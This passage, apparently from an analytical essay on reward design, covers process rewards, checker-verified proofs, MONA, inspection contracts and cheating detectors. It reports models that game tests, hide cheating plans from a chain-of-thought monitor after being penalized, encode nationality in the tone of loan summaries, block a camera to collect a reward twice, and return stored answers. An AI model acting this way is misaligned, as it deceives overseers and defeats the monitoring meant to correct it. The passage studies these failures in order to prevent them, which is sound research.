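Combining step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best average accuracy, 53.3%. Nearly all of its advantage over checked answers alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four, the combination averaged about 46% and checked answers alone about 45%. Stability is the better argument for the combination. On a problem whose answer the developer checks, an empty reply still receives its step score but misses the additional reward for a right answer. Training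 was about as stable as with checked answers alone, although the run that collapsed through repetition used the same combination with the step scores doubled.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that the damage depends on the size of the model. When they used the product of the step scores as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31% of grade-school problems, compared with 71% after training on answers. A 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point.

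On a set of hard problems, the scores used for training kept rising while the share of correct answers barely changed. The models wrote long, neatly numbered solutions with stock phrases and basic errors. These solutions averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from a second scorer, which gave little credit for the style the first had rewarded.

The proposed remedy, VeriGate, uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. The model can't learn from an outcome reward in that situation, which arose for 46% of one set of training problems before the smaller model had any training. VeriGate also compares the scores of different attempts at the same problem, so a style that raised them all equally would not increase the reward.

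Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one over training on answers alone. These are averages of relative gains, which make the improvement look larger than it is. On one competition, the larger model's accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, a relative gain of 50% that amounts to one more problem out of 30. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose by about 3 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

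The experiments give stronger evidence for the gate itself, because without it the smaller model did worse than when it was rewarded for answers alone. But VeriGate relies on the scorer for the hardest problems, and the researchers found that the scorer's scores match correctness least well on harder problem sets. Prendergast's company had the same difficulty in Armenia, where it could watch the manager but didn't know which decisions were right.

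A process reward can also raise accuracy without making the reasoning sounder. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems. A program, rather than a learned scorer, compared the numbers in each step with a reference solution. The reward was the fraction of steps that matched, with a penalty for very long solutions. The model trained this way answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for one rewarded only for answers.

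According to the paper's summary, the process reward also produced more valid steps, but the paper's table shows the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was logically sound in 22% of cases with the process reward, 40% with the outcome reward and 56% before any training. The best result, 60%, came from a reward weighted 90% on the process and 10% on the answer. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect from a program that checks numbers and ignores the argument connecting them. The process reward's advantage in accuracy may also come partly from the last number in a reference solution, which is usually the answer.

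In the DeepMind experiment, step feedback led to sounder reasoning because people judged whether each step made sense. A process reward improves only the parts of the process that the checker can judge.

### Rewarding rigour and checking the checker

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a model whose training rewarded the quality of its reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model that could write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Rewarding final answers helps little with this, since many such problems have no final answer to check.

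Scoring the whole proof avoided the need to define a step. Experts scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to those with a fatal flaw. A checker then learned to list the problems in a proof and score it. Its reward was higher the closer its score came to the expert's.

This reward had a gap. A checker that correctly gave a bad proof 0 could earn full marks while inventing the flaws it listed. The researchers therefore had experts grade the checker's analyses and trained a second checker to do the same. It judges whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The first checker's reward became

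(correct format) × (1 − error in the score) × (quality of the analysis)

The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The second checker, whose approval was now part of the reward, produced the quality figures, so they are weaker evidence than fresh expert grades would have been.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Earlier versions tended to declare their proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. The new reward is

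0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A perfect proof with an accurate, well-argued self-assessment gets a reward of 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the model states that it is worthless and explains why, and 0 if the model claims it is perfect.

This reward gives the model no reason to give up on difficult work, unlike a plain reward for reporting failure. Suppose a proof has a probability p, below one half, of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. If the model reports that the proof is probably wrong and gives a good explanation of why, its average reward is 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), or 0.24 + 0.52p. A deliberately bad proof would get only 0.24, so the model does better by trying. The calculation assumes that the checker scores proofs correctly.

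As the model improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and a fixed checker would fall behind. DeepSeek therefore has the checker analyse each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, DeepSeek runs several more checks to see whether the flaw is real. A proof gets a low label if these checks confirm enough of the analyses, and full marks if they confirm none. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human ones, and DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

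The procedure depends on it being easier to confirm a flaw someone has pointed out than to find it. It also depends on repeated checks making different mistakes. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But the analyses all come from the same model, so they are likely to share some blind spots, and they will all miss any flaw that falls in one.

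The results are nevertheless strong, and human experts graded the competition proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It needed a lot of computing, with at least 64 candidate proofs for each problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

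These results don't overturn DeepSeek's earlier objection to step scorers. The new method still needs continual retraining, which was one of the company's original objections, although much of the labelling is now automatic. The setting also favours the method, because a proof is both the product the user wants and a record of the reasoning, so scoring its rigour comes close to measuring realized value.

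### Penalizing bad intentions

A private chain of thought is different because nobody needs it as a product, and developers value it for what it reveals. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a reward depends on the chain of thought.

Researchers trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat on the tests. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, and a second language model that read this reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. The researchers then lowered the reward when the second model found an intention to cheat in the reasoning. Cheating fell at first. With further training, the model went back to cheating but no longer wrote about its intention, and the second model missed much of the cheating.

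The same reward can produce both stages. Suppose honest work passes the tests 30% of the time and cheating always passes. A pass adds 1 to the reward, and a stated intention to cheat subtracts 1. Cheating openly then earns 0, while honest work earns 0.3 on average, so training favours honest work. But cheating silently earns 1, so once the model has tried it a few times, training reinforces it most strongly.

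The penalty has then made cheating harder to detect. The developer could previously read about it in the model's reasoning and fix the tests, but innocent-looking reasoning is now weaker evidence of honest work, just as a clean log was weaker evidence once some shirking agents had learned to fake it.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward reduces this pressure but may not remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), by Jacob Drori and colleagues, finds that penalizing only a model's final output can also make its reasoning less revealing. The same parameters produce both texts, so training a model to write innocent-looking outputs can make its reasoning look innocent too. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to outputs that avoid the penalty, training reinforces that reasoning as well. The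 researchers found ways to reduce both effects.

### The cost of faking good reasoning

In the running example, a bonus for a clean log was safe only if faking the log took the agent more effort than doing the work. A training algorithm doesn't minimise effort in this way, but it finds some behaviours more easily than others. Leaving an intention out of the chain of thought, padding a solution and numbering its steps neatly are all very easy. It is much harder to write a false proof in which a good checker finds no flaw after 64 attempts. For a model that can do the mathematics, a correct proof may be easier to find than a convincing false one.

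How hard a signal is to fake therefore depends on the checker as much as on the signal. VeriGate's second scorer did not accept the polished wrong solutions that the first had accepted, though a model trained against the second might have learned to get wrong solutions past it too. A score of 85.2 on ProcessBench shows that a scorer is good at finding ordinary mistakes. A test like this can't show how the scorer would perform against a model trained to fool it, because nobody trained the models that wrote the test's solutions to fool the scorers being tested.

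Checkers are also much weaker outside mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tested its method on records of AI agents that searched for information and used tools over many turns. The 4-billion-parameter model that did well on mathematics identified the first error in only 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7% before training. A developer who used it to reward an agent's individual steps would often reward the wrong ones, even if the agent had not learned to fool the checker.

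## Approval in advance and inspection outside the reward

Besides scoring each reasoning step, a developer can use evidence about how a model does its work in other ways. She can have an overseer approve each action before anyone knows its results, so that the model gets no extra reward for corrupting those results later. She can also inspect what the model did and keep most of her findings out of the reward, using them instead to repair faulty tests or decide whether to release the model.

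### The case for supervising process

Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made the general case in a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result. A process-based system divides the work into steps that people can understand, and someone judges each step directly. The essay argues as follows:

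1. In the short term, supervising process lets people use machine learning where they can't measure outcomes, as in long-range forecasting and policy decisions.
2. In the long term, it helps to avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game the measures of their outcomes.
3. Both kinds of system tend to become entrenched, outcome-based ones more so.
4. Either kind could come to dominate the most powerful AI.
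5. Developers should therefore push towards process-based training now.

The point about missing outcomes is the easiest to accept, because nobody can train a model on thousands of completed thirty-year forecasts. The essay gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. But judging the process this way helps only if someone can divide a long task into short ones and judge each on its own, which Ought regards as the fundamental problem.

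The claim that process supervision is safe needs more support. Ought calls it "safety by construction", provided that people understand the role of each component. Readable steps are not enough to meet that condition. The models that learned to write neatly numbered wrong solutions had a scorer judging their steps, and they gamed it, because training can exploit step scores too.

On entrenchment, the essay predicts strong pressure to train whole systems on a single measure, because doing so can almost always improve that measure. Ought hopes that an advanced process-based system could resist by rejecting any change that makes a component's role less clear. A reader replied under the essay that the people running such a system would have little reason to give it this rule, since they would face the same pressure. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, because many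 products can share one general-purpose component.

The essay left open which approach would win, which was reasonable in 2022. Since then, outcome rewards have produced much of the progress in mathematical reasoning and coding. This makes the essay's warning more urgent, but also suggests that giving up outcome rewards would mean losing substantial capability.

### What the safety claim depends on

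Suppose a model thinks in private for an hour and then proposes a change to a company's payroll software. An overseer reads the proposal and scores it before anyone installs the change. She has seen very little of the model's thinking, and the explanation attached to the proposal may not be the real one. Scoring the proposal in advance can still prevent one kind of bad habit. If the change would also give the model access to records it shouldn't see, and that access would help it do better next week, next week's success cannot reinforce the proposal.

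The protection therefore comes much more from where the feedback stops than from how readable the work is. It requires that the model cannot affect the outside world while it thinks, and that training never reinforces an action because of its later effects.

Two dangers remain. The model still has an incentive to make its proposals look better than they are, and it may develop goals that extend beyond the next approval. An overseer approves of actions partly because she expects good consequences, so a model that pursues consequences may do well in training, but nothing guarantees that it pursues the right ones. In an unfamiliar situation, it could act on those goals before any low score corrects it.

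Approval is also hard for the overseer. If a thousand proposals look equally sensible and only one would advance the project, then to pick it out she may need to know almost as much about the project as the model does.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training is short-sighted, and any foresight comes from the overseer:

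1. The model takes one action, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The overseer estimates how useful that action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The model receives this approval, plus any reward the action earns immediately.
4. The algorithm uses that sum alone to adjust the probability of the action. The task then continues, and the same thing happens at the next action.

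Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead credit action i with its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces this with

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of action i.

In an invented example, a model writes tests and then writes code to pass them. An overseer scores the tests for correctness and gives 0.9 to both thorough tests and trivially simple ones. The code then passes half of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are simple. With γ at 1, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the simple tests with 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so the model learns to write simple tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the model has no reason to prefer either. If the overseer adds even a little for coverage, the model learns to write thorough tests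 under MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues use the term multi-step reward hacking for this kind of exploit, where the high total reward depends on at least two of the steps together. They prove that when a model trained with MONA chooses an action, it has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

Potential-based shaping, by contrast, preserves whichever strategy scores best on the measured outcome, even if that strategy is tampering. MONA deliberately changes which strategy scores best. It gives feedback on each step and also stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. In a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah and the discussion below it, the team treats these as separate choices. A developer can score every step and still let later scores reinforce earlier actions, which made the sum of step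 scores so easy to exploit.

### The experiments

The team built three tasks prone to multi-step exploits. In each, both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the programming task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for coverage. The researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary training raised the measured reward every time by teaching the model to write correct but easy tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better code, as judged by tests not used in training. The researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much, and they think this affected how it explored.

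In the loan task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Models trained in the ordinary way got nearly perfect scores with almost no penalties, so they must have been passing the nationality on in some hidden form. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these models' performance collapsed. Models trained with MONA got about 70% of decisions right, and the change did not affect them.

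The hidden form was the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, one model wrote reassuringly about her finances. When the teacher was English instead, it described the same figures as a slim margin that needed careful thought.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to encode information where a monitor doesn't see it, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

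The last task, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The task ends when the camera detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while fully short-sighted agents with accurate approval did the task as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed. But at every level of inaccuracy they tested, some length of planning still gave good performance without hacking.

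### What approval must leave out

The overseer's judgment must not depend on what happened. The researchers tested this requirement on the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model decide from each summary and using its decision as the approval. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to it.

The restriction rules out the popular method of labelling each reasoning step by how often a model reaches the right answer from it. Those labels depend on outcomes, so a step that helps the model exploit the verifier gets a high label. Farquhar and colleagues instead suggest asking the overseer how useful the action looks, assuming that the model will carry on with the task. In a more cautious version, the overseer approves only actions that fit a plan she could complete herself.

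She could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, but this brings back part of the problem. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

The team relaxes the rule somewhat. In the discussion under the blog post, they recommend letting the overseer of an agent that books restaurants on a computer see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent many simple mistakes, and it seems safe because one click can do little to corrupt the overseer's judgment.

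### The costs and what remains open

A model trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximize it. It may also miss good strategies that no overseer would recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for a model to learn with MONA. A model could learn it safely through ordinary training because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

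MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit inside one action. In the programming task, some models wrote code that checked for each expected test and returned the stored answer. A small penalty for long programs kept this from being the best strategy. The developer must therefore choose actions small enough for the overseer to judge, because an "action" that covers a whole day's work can contain a plan with many stages.

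For the systems of January 2025, the researchers advised developers to improve monitoring before turning to MONA, because exploits were still easy enough to notice and correct. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 casts some doubt on that advice, since the agents pursued long plans and broke into another company. But MONA might not have prevented the attack, because training had reinforced some simple habits, such as searching for hidden files, that may need only one action.

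Evidence on realistic tasks is still missing. The language-model experiments had two steps each, and the core team has moved on to other work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisited the grid experiment and confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time and MONA with perfect approval 0% of the time. It then replaced the perfect approval with models that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these, the agent also never hacked, but mostly because it accomplished so little. It did the intended job only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and longer training might help.

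### Paying to look

Approval requires a judgment of every action, whereas an inspector can look at only some of them. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) adds inspection to the hidden-action model. The principal recommends an action, promises a payment for success and commits in advance to a probability of inspection. Inspecting costs her money, and if she finds that the agent did something else, she withholds the payment.

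She may not pay extra for passing an inspection, which rules out the earlier trick of inspecting almost never and offering an enormous payment.

In their example, success is worth 1. The agent can do nothing at no cost and succeed 10% of the time. He can make a moderate effort at a cost of 0.1 and succeed half the time, or a full effort at a cost of 0.35 and succeed every time. The principal can pay 0.1 to check whether he made a full effort.

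| How often she inspects | Payment for success | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| One time in three | 0.375 | 0.59 |

The last row corrects an error in the paper, which has her pay 0.35 and inspect three times in seven. That would leave her 0.61 if the agent made a full effort, but he would earn nothing from it after his cost. He would earn 0.02 on average by doing nothing, so he would do nothing. With the corrected figures, occasional inspection is still the best of the three.

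The same calculation works in the running example. Suppose the principal ignores the log, pays t for each success and inspects with probability p. An agent who shirks now gets his payment only if he succeeds and escapes inspection, so he will work if

0.6t − 1 ≥ 0.2t(1 − p)

If an inspection costs 0.5, she keeps 4.5 whether she always inspects or never does. She keeps slightly more, 4.55, if she inspects 45% of the time and pays 2.04 for a success. Inspecting some of the time is best when an inspection costs between 1/3 and 3/4. She should always inspect if it costs less than that and never inspect if it costs more.

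She can do better by waiting for the result before deciding whether to inspect, an option that the model of Ezra and colleagues doesn't include. She has no payment to withhold after a failure, so she needs to inspect only successes. If she inspects all of them, she pays 1.67 for each honest success and keeps 4.7. Inspecting every success also deters the agent from falsifying the record of success, if the inspection would reveal it.

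A developer has reason to spend limited human inspection time on attempts that passed the tests, because only a passing attempt earns the reward that reinforces an exploit. But if the inspection changes the reward, the model can learn to satisfy the inspector as well as the tests.

### When the auditor also responds to rewards

Ezra's principal keeps to the inspection rate she promised, but an inspector who decides for himself may stop looking when he rarely finds anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with two models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check each answer.

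Let Ω be what the solver gains by misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer. Let D be the difference between the solver's reward for a good answer and its reward when the auditor catches a bad one. The auditor earns C for catching a bad answer, loses F for accusing a good one, and loses K for each audit.

If the auditor checks a fraction p of answers, misbehaving costs the solver pD on average, so it is indifferent when pD = Ω. If the solver behaves well a fraction a of the time, an audit earns (1 − a)C − aF − K, and the auditor is indifferent when this is zero. The equilibrium is therefore

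p = Ω/D and a = (C − K)/(C + F)

The penalty, D, appears only in the formula for how often the auditor checks. If Ω is 1, D is 4, C is 3, K is 0.5 and F is 1, the auditor checks 25% of answers and the solver behaves well 62.5% of the time. If the developer raises D to 10, the auditor checks only 10% of answers and the solver still behaves well 62.5% of the time, so undetected misbehaviour rises from 28% to 34% of all answers.

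A harsher penalty makes the solver more careful at first. Audits then find fewer bad answers and are no longer worthwhile, so the auditor checks less often and misbehaviour becomes attractive again. To improve the solver's behaviour, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising C from 3 to 9 would increase the share of good answers to 85%.

Models in training may not settle at this equilibrium, which Agarwal and colleagues note is generally unstable. They propose changing the rewards during training to keep the solver behaving well while the auditor checks as little as possible. The problem arises when a model learns whether to check, so a developer can also avoid it by fixing the audit rate in the training program.

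One experiment tested rewards that changed during training, using two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor could then propose a test that it predicted the program would fail. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to good results on problems outside the training batch. The controller scored each result as 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed.

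| Method | Wrong programs as a share of all responses, including those that declined to answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues call these wrong programs hallucinations. The reported 52% reduction is between the last two rows. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the hallucination rate was 84% with the simple fixed rewards and 56.75% with changing rewards, a reduction of 32%.

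Part of the improvement comes from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards got a larger share of its attempted problems right, but it solved fewer problems in total than the one trained with simple fixed rewards. By the researchers' own scale of values, this solver did worse than the untrained model. The researchers also ran each method only once. The rewards depended on reliable tests to decide which programs were correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well an auditor would do without such tests.

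### Detecting attempts that fail

An inspector also has to know what to look for. Developers often learn about cheating from exploits that worked, and *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed how misleading these examples can be. The researchers collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model could edit the tests in some attempts and only read them in others.

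A language model judged whether each final program or test file contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a stored answer. The researchers then trained one set of detectors to recognize every shortcut and another to recognize only those that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set. Where the model being judged could edit the tests, only 13% of the shortcuts in the evaluation data passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

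Each detector's score is how often it rated a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest attempt at the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With editable tests, detectors that read the model's internal states scored between 0.962 and 0.998 when trained on all shortcuts, but between 0.133 and 0.650 when trained only on successful ones. Most of the scores in the second group were below 0.5, meaning those detectors usually rated the shortcut as less suspicious than the honest attempt.

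This is probably because failed shortcuts were labeled as innocent in their training data. If a model deletes one test and then fails another, a detector trained on this data learns to treat the deletion as acceptable. It learns partly to predict whether an exploit succeeds, but the developer needs evidence of whether the model attempted one. The gap persisted when the researchers matched the number of examples, and it appeared again with a Llama model. It was much smaller when the model could not edit the tests, so training on successful exploits does not always make a detector much worse.

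Jiang and colleagues also used their detectors during reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty that rose with the detector's score for cheating. Without a penalty, between 82% and 91% of the passing solutions were cheats. Strong penalties based on internal states reduced the share to between 1% and 5%. A maximum penalty of 0.5 left it at 81%, because a detected shortcut could still earn 0.5, more than an honest failure.

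A detector that looked only at the words in the code did well at first. By the 240th training step, its score had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of passing solutions in training were cheats again. The model had mostly stopped writing the comments that revealed the shortcuts. Another detector, which used the model's internal states and was not part of the reward, still flagged 96% of these cheats.

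### Why an unrewarded signal can stay informative

Both detectors monitored the same model, but only one could reduce its reward. Training therefore pushed the model to evade that detector and gave it no direct incentive to evade the other. The type of signal also matters, since the internal-state detectors stayed accurate even when they affected the reward. That test ran for at most 360 steps and used only Qwen3-8B, and nobody designed an attack specifically to defeat the detectors.

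In the running example, the log is more useful to the developer for detecting tampering if it doesn't affect payment. If she pays only for recorded successes, the agent gains nothing by faking the log. An agent who works produces an unclean log 10% of the time, while one who tampers with the record of success produces an unclean log 90% of the time. Among recorded successes, an unclean log is therefore strong evidence of tampering. If she starts to withhold payment whenever the log is unclean, a tampering agent has a reason to fake the log as well, and she learns less from the log.

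An ordinary principal loses money by ignoring the log, but a developer pays nothing for the rewards she gives a model, so she can more easily leave some evidence out of them. This is a reason to keep a model's reasoning text out of the reward, and the experiment in which a penalized model stopped writing down its plans to cheat supports doing so.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought. It also said that monitorability (how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour) had fallen with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. These statements don't establish why it fell, but they are a reason not to assume that unrewarded reasoning will stay informative.

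A model's written reasoning could become less revealing in several ways. Habits that training rewards in the final answer can spread to the reasoning before it. A penalty on tokens, which many developers have reason to impose, encourages the model to leave more of its reasoning unwritten. A more capable model may also be able to carry out an exploit without writing down a plan, just as a person can do a familiar sum without writing out the steps.

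The developer can also select for concealment without putting the signal in the reward. Suppose she trains 20 versions of a model that all cheat, each with a 5% chance of hiding it, and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms. There is a 64% chance that at least one version hides its cheating, in which case she will release one that does. If she instead uses the alarms to find and repair the tests that the models exploited, she removes the reward for cheating and doesn't favour the version that hides it best.
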